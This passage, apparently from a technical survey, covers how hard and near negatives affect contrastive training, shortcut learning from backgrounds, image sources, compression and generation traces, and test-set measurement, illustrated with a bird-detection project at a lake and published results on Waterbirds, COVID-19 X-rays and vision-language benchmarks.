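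According to the first proposition, a network can reach the lowest possible loss whether or not it represents a given feature. A network that encodes only colour gives both copies of an image the same embedding and spreads different images evenly, and so does one that encodes only shape. Reaching the lowest loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the network learns both colour and shape.

The second proposition is that if the anchor, the positive and all the negatives in each comparison share a feature, such as colour, then every network that minimises the loss suppresses that feature. Red images are compared only with other red images, and blue images only with other blue images, so the loss is lowest when the images of each colour spread over the whole sphere. Red and blue images are then distributed in the same way, so the embedding carries no information about colour.

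If every negative for the marked bird were a plain-billed bird on the same water, contrastive training would suppress water as a cue, as the group wants. It would also suppress the overall shape of a grebe, so the classifier might mistake a kitchen with a dark spot for the marked bird, as the three-detector classifier did.

Strictly, the proposition applies only if the feature is equal in every comparison, so it no longer applies once the negatives include dissimilar images such as herons and kitchens. But in the experiments, the negatives were random images, and strongly emphasising the hardest ones was enough to weaken the colour feature. Adding a few dissimilar negatives may therefore not help much if the loss gives them almost no weight.

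The jaguar study may show such an exchange. A jaguar's two flanks have different patterns, so a mirrored photograph shows a pattern that the real flank doesn't have. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues used mirrored photographs as negatives, which match the originals in colour, texture and lighting. With a triplet loss, this raised the average background ratio of six networks from 0.30 to 0.41. With the ArcFace loss, it lowered the ratio for the wildlife model from 0.31 to between 0.22 and 0.26, so the exchange is not inevitable.

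#### Implicit feature modification

To make a network learn several features at once, Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification. Instead of editing the images, it changes their embeddings during training. It moves each negative towards the anchor and the positive away from it, which weakens whatever features the network is currently using to tell them apart. For a step of size $\varepsilon$, the loss becomes

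$$L_\varepsilon=-\log\frac{e^{(s_0-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s_0-\varepsilon)/\tau}+e^{(s_1+\varepsilon)/\tau}+\dots+e^{(s_K+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

The network trains on the average of this loss and the ordinary one. The change is equivalent to requiring the positive to be more similar to the anchor than the negatives are by a margin of $2\varepsilon$. If the positive has a similarity of 0.9 to the anchor and the only negative has a similarity of 0.5, the ordinary loss at a temperature of 0.1 is 0.018. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ it is 0.127, about seven times as large, so training continues for longer after the first useful feature has separated the images.

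On the artificial images, Robinson and colleagues' method improved the representation of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. The gains on photographs were small, with accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes rising from 80.4% to between 80.7% and 81.1%. In scans of patients with lung disease, the embeddings explained 62% of the variation in a measure of lung function, up from 57%. Robinson and colleagues did not test look-alike species or misleading backgrounds.

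### Editing the photographs

A more direct remedy is to break the link between bird and habitat in the training set. Roder and Schweighofer automated this:

1. People mark which squares of a coarse grid contain the bird in 287 training photographs.
2. A network learns from these to find the bird in all the other photographs.
3. An image generator fills the space behind each bird, which produces a complete background.
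4. During training, the program pastes each bird onto a randomly chosen background.

They compared this with several earlier methods. Two of these balance the groups. Group DRO concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss, and DFR retrains only the last layer on a set with equal numbers from every group. A third method, by Chang and colleagues, also edits photographs. It adds matched negatives, which are pictures with the bird removed and the scene kept, and trains the network to give them a low probability for that bird's class.

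| Training | Worst group, with 240 counter-examples | Worst group, without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues' edited pictures | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Swapped backgrounds | about 93% | about 92% |

Without counter-examples to balance, both balancing methods did worse than ordinary training, while both editing methods still worked. Chang and colleagues' method also adds pictures of the same bird against different surroundings, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of the matched negatives.

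The edits did not have to look realistic. Filling the gap with the photograph's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points. Removing the whole bird was more important. Accuracy fell sharply when the grid labels left the bird's edges in the background, but including some extra background with the bird did little harm.

Misleading backgrounds hurt large pretrained models too. Without further training, CLIP reached a worst-group accuracy of 31.5% on Waterbirds, and SAM 3 reached 38.0%. Qwen3-VL reached 70.6% with an instruction to ignore the background and did much worse without it. CLIP did far better on a similar test with four dog breeds, so the unusual categories "waterbird" and "landbird" may explain part of its low accuracy on Waterbirds.

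Other editing methods follow the same principle. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) generates four backgrounds for each training image, including both land and water for Waterbirds. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that training on counterfactual images (edited versions of the originals) improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 12% over standard training.

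A small number of edited pairs may be enough to stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses pairs that often amount to less than 3% of the training data. Both pictures in a pair show the same class and differ only in the shortcut, such as one bird on land and on water. These pairs are the reverse of matched negatives, which keep the shortcut and change the defining feature. At each step, the method first adjusts the network to treat the two pictures alike. If the network's predictions still differ within too many pairs, the method shrinks the ordinary training step that follows.

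#### Shuffling the backgrounds of similar aircraft

Waterbirds combines many species into two classes, so it doesn't test look-alikes. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used fine-grained classes in *Beyond Objects*, including aircraft as similar as the Boeing 747-300 and 747-400. In one experiment, they had ten real photographs of each of 100 aircraft types and generated 100 more. A captioning model described the background and pose in each real photograph, and the image generator used these descriptions.

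| Backgrounds and poses in the generated images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From real photographs of the same aircraft type | 64.4% |
| Ten general descriptions, used for every type | 66.5% |
| 100 descriptions written by a language model | 72.1% |
| From real photographs of all types | 73.8% |

Sharing backgrounds across all types added 9.4 points, but it also made the images more varied. The ten general descriptions, which don't favour any type but offer little variety, added only 2.1 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from variety, although shuffling the real descriptions provides variety and avoids favouring any type without extra work.

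### Training on mistakes

Hard-example methods select counter-examples from the images a classifier gets wrong. A network that relies on water as a cue will misclassify marked birds on land and plain-billed birds on water, so these photographs are the most useful for training it.

*HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea without retraining the whole network. It finds the validation images with the highest loss in each class, then alters the embeddings of some training images so that a new last layer trained on them makes fewer errors on those hard images. The paper's comparison includes JTT, an older method that gives misclassified training images more weight, and *DDB* (2025), which learns from 20 to 40 counter-examples per class how to generate more. The second test, MetaShift, contains images of cats and dogs in settings absent from training.

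| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.6% | 64.1% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 64.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 66.0% |
| DFR | 92.3% | 72.8% |
| HSFM | 93.1% | 77.2% |
| DDB | 93.0% | 81.2% |

On Waterbirds, the best balancing, editing and hard-example methods score within a percentage point of each other. The ranking also depends on how researchers select the final model. Group DRO scores 91.4% here but 82.2% in Roder and Schweighofer's table, probably because the higher figure comes from selecting the model using group labels and the lower one from selecting it by average accuracy.

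HSFM also had plenty of counter-examples to learn from. In the Waterbirds validation set, 599 of the 1,199 photographs show a bird in the wrong habitat, compared with 5% of the training set. If the validation set had the same mix of habitats as the training set, the method would find few misclassified counter-examples.

HSFM and DFR succeed by changing only the last layer, so the network must already have had features that distinguish the birds, and ordinary training had given too much weight to the background. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. If no earlier training required a network to recognize a particular bill mark, the network may have no feature for it, and retraining the last layer can't add one.

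HSFM had mixed results on fine-grained classes. Compared with ordinary training, the better of its two versions raised accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1% on cars and from 91.1% to 97.3% on flowers, but lowered it from 75.0% to 72.9% on the 200 bird species. Concentrating on mistakes does not reliably help when the main difficulty is that the classes look alike rather than that the classifier relies on a shortcut.

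### Selecting only difficult examples

*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of replacing a full training set with a coreset, a small selection of its examples. It tests five measures of difficulty and several selection rules on ten datasets with known shortcuts.

One measure, EL2N, compares a trained model's probabilities with the correct label, so an example is difficult if the model gets it wrong. Another, SelfSup, groups the embeddings into clusters and treats examples far from the centre of their cluster as difficult. With 40% of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was:

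| Examples kept | Difficulty by model error (EL2N) | Difficulty by embedding (SelfSup) |
|---|---|---|
| Most difficult | 74.6% | 50.9% |
| Intermediate | 50.5% | 69.2% |
| Easiest | 30.2% | 37.1% |

A random 40% selection gave 58.2%, and a random selection balanced by group gave 83.3%. Many of the birds in the wrong habitat were among the model's errors, but the embedding measure was much less useful for finding them. Anyone looking for counter-examples should therefore search the classifier's mistakes as well as the photographs that look unusual, though knowing the habitat of each photograph is more useful than either.

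Difficulty was an unreliable guide to which examples to keep on at least one dataset. For celebrity photographs in which sex is a shortcut for predicting hair colour, keeping the examples with the largest errors gave 38.3%, compared with 79.0% for keeping those with the smallest errors.

In very small selections, the most difficult examples often trained worse classifiers than random ones did, even though they had the weakest link between class and shortcut. When Dharmasiri and colleagues gave every selection the same balance of groups, the most difficult examples within each group still did no better than random ones, and sometimes did worse. Some difficult examples are mislabelled or too unusual to help a classifier generalise. Leaving out the hardest 3% helped in several cases where selecting the most difficult examples had failed badly, including selections of 2% and 5% of Waterbirds.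 Five percent of that dataset is about 240 photographs, so keeping only the images its classifier gets wrong may be risky for a project with just a few hundred.

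## How can a set of negatives create new shortcuts?

A near negative can remove one shortcut and introduce another, depending on its source. If the negatives come from one archive, camera or image generator and the positives from another, any trace of the source predicts the label. As with mismatched habitats, testing on images from the same sources will not reveal the problem.

### Chest X-rays from separate collections

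In 2020 many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, often taking positives from a new collection of COVID-19 images and negatives from older collections. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this set-up. Its 408 positives came from figures in scientific papers and other web sources, and its 112,120 negatives came from a single American hospital. These were near negatives in overall appearance, since both classes were chest X-rays.

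DeGrave and colleagues built a second dataset in which the two classes had more similar origins. Its 96,270 negatives came from one hospital in Valencia, Spain, and its 1,596 positives from several hospitals in the same region. They trained models on each dataset and tested them on both. The models had AUROCs of 99.2% and 99.5% on new X-rays from the training collections, but only 76% and 70% on the other dataset. Since guessing scores 50%, the models lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing.

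The models trained on the Spanish data failed in the same way as the others, so a shared region did not prevent the failure. The two Spanish collections still came from different hospitals and covered different years.

DeGrave and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. They found the same drop with simpler networks, and also when they counted a test X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

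DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the features the models were using. X-rays carry a small marker that shows which side of the body is which, and its style differed between the collections. They swapped the markers of one positive and one negative image. The swap raised the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image from about one in a million to even, although the lungs had not changed. When they instead swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, at most four swaps had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the odds, because patients' positions differed between the two collections.

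#### Hiding the lungs

In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) hid the lungs in every X-ray by covering the centre with a black square, then trained a network to identify which collection each image came from. Its AUROC for separating the COVID-19 collection from each of three others was 92.8%, 98.7% and 99.3%. Most published studies had taken all their COVID-19 images from that collection, so a network could have scored well in them without using the lungs.

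In a second experiment, also with the lungs hidden, Maguolo and Nanni trained a network on COVID-19 images and two of the other collections, then tested it with negatives from the third, a source it had not seen in training. AUROC fell to 68% and 62% for two of the collections. For the last one, which contains X-rays of children, it was 36% or 42%, depending on how they split the COVID-19 images. An AUROC below 50% means the network usually rated the children's X-rays as more likely to show COVID-19 than the actual COVID-19 images.

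Maguolo and Nanni suggest that the COVID-19 collection had few distinctive features because doctors all over the world had contributed to it. The network therefore learned what the negative collections looked like and labelled nearly everything else as positive. If all the negatives for the lake classifier came from one ringing station, it might likewise label any bird photographed elsewhere as marked.

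The remedy is to have every source supply both classes, as DeGrave and Janizek recommend to hospitals in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The near negatives specified for the lake already come from the same cameras as the positives, but the ratio of the two species should also be similar across cameras.

### Traces of the camera

Photographs can also differ in ways that people can't see. The camera, its settings, JPEG compression, resizing and sharpening all leave faint patterns in the pixels. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied why vision encoders, the networks that turn images into embeddings, record these traces.

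They attribute this to a correlation between subjects and camera settings in large training sets. In a collection of captioned web images, for example, photographs of birds had different typical exposure times from photographs of kitchens. Far negatives for the lake could therefore differ from the positives in exposure as well as in content.

To test the explanation, Stojnić and colleagues defined 22 combinations of JPEG settings and assigned one at random to each ImageNet class. They then recompressed the training images. A chosen share of each class got the assigned setting, and the rest got random ones. As that share grew, three things happened:

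- The network's features revealed more about the JPEG settings. They also revealed more about resizing, camera make and aperture, which nobody had manipulated.
- Accuracy on ordinary test images eventually fell.
- Accuracy rose on test images that had the same link between class and compression.

Stojnić and colleagues also measured how compression affects which images an encoder embeds close together. They gave a test image the same JPEG settings as either its own class or the other classes, then classified it by its nearest neighbours in the embedding. The gap in accuracy widened as the link between class and compression in training grew stronger. This is a problem for anyone who grades negatives by embedding distance, since a photograph may be close to the target's photographs partly because it shares their compression.

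In ordinary datasets the effect is probably modest. In the standard ImageNet training set, the link between class and JPEG settings was only 0.047 on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). Weak artificial links caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. But a small project that photographs each species with a different camera creates a perfect link between species and camera.

Training on images with altered colours, blur and greyscale conversion made the network much less sensitive to these traces and raised its accuracy on a test set of sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. Blur is risky for the lake, however, because it could also remove a small mark on a bill.

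### Negatives that look generated

An image generator can supply look-alike negatives when real ones are scarce, but it leaves traces in the images it produces. If all the positives are real photographs and all the negatives are generated, a network can learn to tell them apart by those traces.

Suppose the three-detector classifier from the lake gets a fourth detector, for generation artefacts. It fires on 95% of generated images and 1% of real ones. All the negatives are generated pictures of plain-billed birds on water, so water and bird shape carry no information. For a real plain-billed bird, both the mark detector and the artefact detector stay silent, and the odds that it is the target are

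$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{0.99}{0.05}=2.2$$

which is a probability of 69%. The missing mark divides the odds by nine, but the missing artefacts multiply them by about 20. If half of the negatives were real photographs of the same species, the probability would fall to 17%. If the positives included the same share of generated images as the negatives, it would be 10%, as in the earlier calculation with near negatives only.

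The matched negatives proposed for the lake can create a new shortcut. If someone paints out the mark on every negative but leaves the positives untouched, traces of the editing predict the label perfectly. The filter in RECOUNT avoided this problem because the generator produced the galleries for both the target and its look-alikes.

#### Evidence from text search

The clearest measurements come from text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, trained retrievers, which rank documents by their relevance to a query. Training used InfoNCE, with the query as the anchor and a relevant document as the positive. Some negatives were real documents found by keyword search, and others were texts that a language model had written to look relevant without being so. Zhang and colleagues scored the order of the first ten results from 0 to 100 on four benchmarks:

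| Negatives | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | NQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real documents | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| Generated texts | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Both | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |
| Both, with the remedy below | 71.78 | 57.23 | 78.17 | 59.02 |

The retrievers became almost useless when trained with only generated negatives. In training, the relevant document was real and the negatives were generated, so a model could succeed by telling real text from generated text, which doesn't help when searching through real documents.

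More carefully written negatives did not solve the problem. When the language model first identified why a document answered the query and then wrote a negative in which one of those reasons no longer held, the score on mMARCO-zh rose to 34.58, but the scores on NQ and TriviaQA stayed close to zero.

Mixing 15 real negatives with three generated ones for each query lowered the score on three of the four benchmarks. Early in training, a generated negative had about 1.3 times the weight of a real one in the loss. Later it had less than 1% of that weight, because the model had learned to recognise generated text. Zhang and colleagues call this a source-dependent shortcut, and they attribute the lower scores to updates that trained the model to separate real from generated documents instead of relevant from irrelevant ones.

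In their remedy, the language model writes the more careful negatives in the style of real documents from the collection. An additional loss term spreads the generated negatives over a range of similarities to the query, so that similarity no longer indicates which texts are generated. On TriviaQA, leaving out the loss term reduced the score from 59.02 to 57.61, and using ordinary generated texts reduced it to 57.11.

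These results apply to images only by analogy, but generated images seem to carry comparable traces. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, all saved with the same JPEG settings. The networks were still about as sensitive to compression and resizing as networks trained on real photographs. This suggests the generator had reproduced the processing traces in its own training images.

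### Negatives that require only a switch

A negative can also create a shortcut by making the task too easy. *LGCount* (D'Alessandro, Mahdavi-Amiri and Hamarneh, 2026) describes this problem in a system that counts the objects named in a written request. The system produces a density map, an image whose values add up to the count.

The standard training set, FSC-147, labels only one category in each photograph, so a network can do well by counting whatever object repeats and ignoring the request. D'Alessandro and colleagues point out that adding requests for absent objects to fix this, with an empty map as the correct answer, creates another shortcut. The network only has to output either an empty map or the same map it would have produced before, so it still never has to separate two kinds of object in the same picture.

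SAM 3 separately estimates whether the named object is present, and this estimate acts as a switch. That may be why hard negatives improved the estimate but hardly changed the outlines.

To require a real comparison, D'Alessandro and colleagues put two labelled categories into each image. They first tried joining two photographs, but the visible seam showed the network where one category ended and the other began. Their solution works as follows:

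1. An image generator draws a scene with one category of object.
2. An editing model replaces those objects with a similar category and keeps the container, lighting and arrangement.
3. An existing counting program marks the objects in both versions.
4. A program joins part of one version to part of the other.
5. A vision model looks for objects that the editing model failed to replace. The program corrects their labels, or discards the image if too few objects changed.

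Each object is then a positive under one request and a negative under the other. Even if the edited half contains artefacts, a model cannot use them to tell which half to count, because that depends on the request.

Adding these images to training reduced the average error from 12.68 to 7.97 objects per image on LOOKALIKES, and from 9.57 to 7.06 on FSC-147. Part of the gain may come from greater variety, because the added images covered several hundred pairs of categories, while FSC-147 has only 89 categories for training. D'Alessandro and colleagues base their argument for the on-off switch on the structure of the task and do not report an experiment with absent-object requests alone.

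### Wrong answers that need no picture

When the negatives are sentences, their wording can reveal the answer. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, examined this with CompHall, a set of 2,860 multiple-choice questions about positions, colours, counts and part-whole relations in photographs. Each question has a correct answer, a near negative and a far negative, so guessing scores 33.3%.

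One part-whole question has the near negative "The pants is wearing the man", which anyone can reject without seeing the photograph. Chodavarapu wrote 500 more questions of this type and replaced the photographs with a plain grey image. Six vision-language models still answered 66% to 95% of them correctly. With one wording of the instructions, every model did better without the photographs than with them.

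The problem was already known. *SugarCrepe* (2023), which Chodavarapu cites, is a test with hard-negative captions whose subtitle promises to fix "hackable benchmarks".

#### What the fine-tuning taught

Chodavarapu then fine-tuned three models on CompHall's training questions. The loss rewarded the correct answer and penalised the model for scoring a negative too close to it. Because of a programming error, 97% of the positions that the first version of the loss scored were image placeholders instead of words of the answer. This version left overall accuracy on CompHall almost unchanged but damaged the two models that Chodavarapu trained with it. One of them fell from 63.1% to 12.6% on an independent counting test.

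With the corrected loss, all three models improved on questions about position in CV-Bench, an independent test with other images and other question writers. These questions have two options, so guessing scores 50%:

| Training questions | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 62.8% | 63.8% |
| All four types | 60.8% | 85.9% | 69.8% |
| Position only | 64.5% | 87.1% | 68.7% |
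| All types except position | 57.6% | 66.1% | 66.1% |

Training on all types produced gains of 3.2, 23.1 and 6.0 points. Most of the improvement required questions about position, so the models had learned more than how to handle multiple-choice questions.

These gains did not extend to most other tasks. Training on all types did not improve counting on CV-Bench in any model. On true-or-false statements about position, LLaVA-NeXT gained the most, about three points. On CompHall itself, LLaVA-NeXT gained 6.9 points, while the other two models' scores did not change significantly. LLaVA-1.5 gained 2.6 points with the photographs and 5.4 points without them, so it had apparently learned more about the wording than about the images. It also became more likely to report objects that were absent.

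Another result suggests that the negatives created a shortcut. Chodavarapu trained LLaVA-NeXT only on questions whose answer was "left" or "right", so "above" and "below" appeared only as wrong options. After training, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 78.8% on CV-Bench's vertical questions, where both options were vertical. It fell from 46.3% to 41.5% on CompHall's vertical questions, which also offer other directions. The model may have learned to reject words that were always wrong in training. However, CompHall has only 41 vertical questions, and Chodavarapu did not test this explanation directly.

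It is also unclear whether the negatives contributed to the gains. LLaVA-1.5 scored 51.3% on CompHall when trained on the correct answers alone and 51.5% when trained with the full loss, which includes negatives. Chodavarapu did not repeat this comparison for LLaVA-NeXT, the model with the 23-point gain.

### Real and generated pairs that match

Detectors of AI-generated images have to learn the artefacts that are a nuisance in the lake example, so their shortcuts are all the other differences between real and generated images. *BIAS-ID* (2026) describes earlier work in which detectors learned to rely on file format and image size, because the real images came from ImageNet and the generated ones from a collection with different formats and sizes.

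Content can mislead a detector too. *SFLD* (2025) reports that one well-known detector failed badly on generated pictures of bedrooms, a subject absent from its training data. *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) recommends matching the content of generated training images to that of the real ones, so that the detector does not become an object classifier.

The closest match comes from making each generated image out of a real one. Many generators compose a picture as a compact code, which a component called a decoder turns into pixels. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024) uses this to make matched pairs:

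1. Take a real photograph and convert it into the generator's code.
2. Let the decoder turn the code back into an image, which has the same content and size as the original but carries the decoder's traces.
3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the photographs from their reconstructions.

The method even worked when the "real" images were computer-drawn textures, which suggests that the difference within each pair matters more than what the pictures show.

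*Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that the detector worked well on images from generators with the same decoder but had difficulty with others. A detector trained on perfectly matched pairs learns only the difference between the images in each pair, and different decoders leave different traces.

Another method, B-Free (2025), makes its pairs by using a generator to repaint parts of real photographs, according to *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026). That paper recommends combining several image reconstruction methods because any single one covers too few kinds of artefact.

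Matching can also be partial. *Defake-o3* (2026) used 8,000 real and 8,000 generated images, all at least 1,024 pixels on the longer side. It converted every image to high-quality JPEG and cropped the generated ones to the proportions of the real photographs, because a square shape would otherwise have indicated a generated image. It used captions of real photographs as prompts for 1,500 of the generated images.

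### Checking a new set

The same ideas provide several checks that the group on the lake could run before training its classifier:

1. **Hide the bird.** Crop each photograph so that the bird is in the middle, then cover the middle with a black square of fixed size. Train a classifier to separate the two species from what remains. Its accuracy should be close to 50%. With 200 test photographs, half of each species, a classifier that only guesses will score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, so a score of 65% would reveal a difference in background, camera or season.
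2. **Use the metadata alone.** Give a simple classifier the image dimensions, file size, compression quality, camera model, date and time of day, but no pixels. If it can predict the species, the group should balance the photographs on whichever property it used.
3. **Test one visual property at a time.** *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* does this for chest X-rays, with classifiers that each respond to a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. They found differences in both properties between positives and negatives in COVIDx, an early public dataset. They found none in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled.
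4. **Pass both classes through one pipeline.** Use the same program to crop, resize and compress every photograph. This does not erase all earlier differences. As *BIAS-ID* notes, resizing can itself introduce a bias if the originals had different resolutions, so the group should also match the original sizes.
5. **Edit both classes.** For every negative with its mark painted out, make a positive in which the same tool repaints an equally large patch elsewhere on the bill and leaves the mark in place. Both classes then contain traces of the editing.

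A written test needs a sixth check, in which the model answers the questions without the images. Chodavarapu also recommends asking every two-option question in both orders. When the questions were asked only in the original order, LLaVA-1.5's gain on CV-Bench looked about twice as large as it was, and Idefics2's gain almost disappeared.

The first three checks show which shortcuts are available, but not whether the trained classifier uses them. The group can test this as DeGrave and colleagues did with side markers, by swapping the suspicious feature between images of a marked and a plain-billed bird and comparing the change in scores with the change from swapping random patches of the same size. A test at another lake would also help, but a good result there would not rule out a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that some differences between their positives and negatives, such as patient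 position, were similar in both of their datasets.

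## How does the choice of test negatives change the measured accuracy?

A test score describes a classifier together with the negatives in the test. Suppose the classifier for the lake finds 95% of the photographs that show a marked bird, and wrongly accepts 0.1% of far negatives and 10% of near ones. The cameras take 10,000 photographs, and 100 of them (1%) show a marked bird. If the other 9,900 are all far negatives:

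- correct detections: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- false alarms: 0.001 × 9,900 = 9.9
- precision, the share of detections that are correct: 95/(95 + 9.9) = 91%

If 500 of the 9,900 show a plain-billed bird instead:

- false alarms: 0.1 × 500 + 0.001 × 9,400 = 59.4
- precision: 95/(95 + 59.4) = 62%

The classifier has not changed, and look-alikes make up only 5% of the photographs. Other shares give these results:

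| Look-alikes among all photographs | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 83% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 62% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 31% | 97.9% |

Accuracy is the share of all photographs that the classifier gets right. It hardly shows the problem because most photographs are easy negatives, and even a program that rejected every photograph would be 99% accurate.

Precision can also be misleading. On a test set of 100 marked and 100 plain-billed birds, the same classifier makes 95 correct detections and 10 false alarms, for a precision of 90%. This is almost the same as its precision on the lake without look-alikes.

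AUROC depends on the mix of negatives in the test set, though not on how rare the target is. It equals the average of the AUROCs for each grade of similarity, weighted by that grade's share of the negatives. For example, a classifier that has an AUROC of 99.9% against far negatives and 92% against near ones has an AUROC of 99.5% on a test set in which 5% of the negatives are near.

### Negative set bias

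Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, made the first measurement of what they called negative set bias. They took six datasets that all contained labelled cars and people, and tested whether "not a car" meant the same thing in each:

1. For each dataset, they trained a standard detector of the time on 100 positives and 1,000 negatives from that dataset.
2. They tested it on positives and negatives from the same dataset.
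3. They tested it again with positives from the same dataset, but with negatives pooled from all six.

Both tests used 10 positives and 20,000 negatives per run, so the target was equally rare in each. The score was average precision, which averages precision over thresholds from strict to lenient and reaches 100 when every positive ranks above every negative.

| Dataset | Cars, own negatives | Cars, pooled negatives | People, own negatives | People, pooled negatives |
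|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 67.6 | 53.8 | 67.4 | 52.2 |
| LabelMe | 62.4 | 51.3 | 68.6 | 58.0 |
| PASCAL | 56.3 | 47.1 | 53.8 | 42.6 |
| ImageNet | 60.5 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 100 | 100 |
| MSRC | 74.5 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 71.5 |

Scores for SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL fell by 15 to 22% of their original value. Torralba and Efros concluded that the detectors confused some of the new negatives with the target. They attributed ImageNet's stable scores to the variety of its own negatives, and thought Caltech-101 and MSRC were too easy.

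The fall has two possible causes, which the experiment does not separate. The pooled negatives may resemble cars more closely, or the detector may have done worse on them because its training negatives came from only one dataset. ImageNet's scores rose, so the pool was, if anything, easier for its detectors than ImageNet's own negatives.

Negatives account for only part of the difference between datasets. Pooling them lowered the average score for cars from 70.0 to 64.1. In a separate experiment, where the test positives also came from other datasets, the average fell from 72.4 to 44.8.

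Torralba and Efros also asked whether a negative set is large enough to show what a classifier has learned. Water is a shortcut for recognising boats, as it can be for the marked bird, so they argued that the negatives must include many rivers, lakes and seas without boats. A test set also needs such pictures to reveal whether a boat detector is responding to water. They did not test this argument because it would have required a huge number of labelled negatives.

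### The same test with deep features

The 2011 detectors used hand-designed features. In *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) examined whether features from a deep network trained on ImageNet would remove the bias. They trained classifiers to recognise cows in one image collection and tested them on cows from three others. They took the test negatives either from the same collection as the test cows or from the training collection.

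The table shows how far average precision on the other collections fell below the classifier's score on its own collection:

| Training collection | Drop, negatives from the test collection | Drop, negatives from the training collection |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL | 12% | 18% |
| SUN | 60% | 32% |
| ETH80 | 93% | 88% |
| MSRCORID | 78% | 41% |

The largest change was for the classifier trained on MSRCORID and tested on PASCAL's cows, whose average precision rose from 14.1 with PASCAL's negatives to 69.4 with MSRCORID's. Much of the lower score therefore came from mistaking PASCAL's negatives for cows rather than from failing to recognise PASCAL's cows. Tommasi and colleagues concluded that negative bias persists whichever features the classifier uses, although the PASCAL classifier did slightly worse with its own negatives.

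The higher score is not necessarily the more accurate one because, like one of the COVID-19 networks, the classifier may have learned mainly what its training negatives look like. It could then score well on PASCAL's cow images without being able to recognise cows.

### Wrong options in multiple-choice questions

Many tests of vision-language models pair a photograph with four possible names, and the three wrong names are the test negatives. Suppose a model recognises grebes but can't distinguish between grebe species. If the other options are a heron, a duck and a gull, it always answers correctly. With one other grebe among the options it is right half the time, and with three other grebes a quarter of the time. If the test draws its wrong options at random from 200 species, four of them grebes, the model scores about 98% on photographs of grebes.

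Multiple-choice tests often use wrong options chosen at random, as *VLM4Bio* (Maruf, Daw and colleagues, 2024) did in its main test of species recognition. GPT-4V, a leading model at the time, gave the right scientific name for 82.6% of bird photographs when it could choose from options, but for only 17.4% without them. *VLM4Bio* also compared wrong options of different difficulty, and accuracy was lowest when they were most closely related to the correct species.

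Yu and colleagues tested a newer model, InternVL3, on multiple-choice questions about the birds in CUB-200-2011. Its accuracy was 99.76% when the questions asked for the class (bird or insect, for example), 90.75% when the options were different genera, and 61.18% when the options were species of the same genus. The questions also became more specific at each step, so the decline does not measure the effect of the options alone.

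#### Changing only the options

In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave five models ImageNet photographs with four class names each, and changed only the wrong names. They drew these either at random or from the classes that a separate classifier, EVA-02, tended to confuse with the right one. The confusable names lowered accuracy by 10 to 15%. An earlier study had reported only a slight decrease from harder options, but Kisel and colleagues found that this did not hold for newer models.

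Even the harder options made the task easier than choosing from all 1,000 class names. The experiments also left out most wild animals, because labelling them correctly requires expert knowledge, so the results provide little evidence about look-alike species.

When the wrong options are classes that look similar to the right one, some of them may also be correct. Kisel and colleagues relabelled 31,250 ImageNet photographs and found that about 38% showed objects from more than one class. They therefore excluded from the wrong options any name that also applied to the photograph. Label errors can affect measured accuracy as much as the choice of options does. When the models named objects without a short list to choose from, the corrected labels raised one model's accuracy by 10.8 points.

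#### How designers choose similar options

*African or European Swallow?* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2024) used a multiple-choice test with confusing wrong answers. For each photograph, a CLIP model ranked all the class names in the dataset, and the three highest-ranked wrong names became the incorrect options. Twelve models averaged between 42% and 64% across nine datasets, where guessing would score 25%. There was no version with random options for comparison, so it is unclear how much the similar names lowered these scores.

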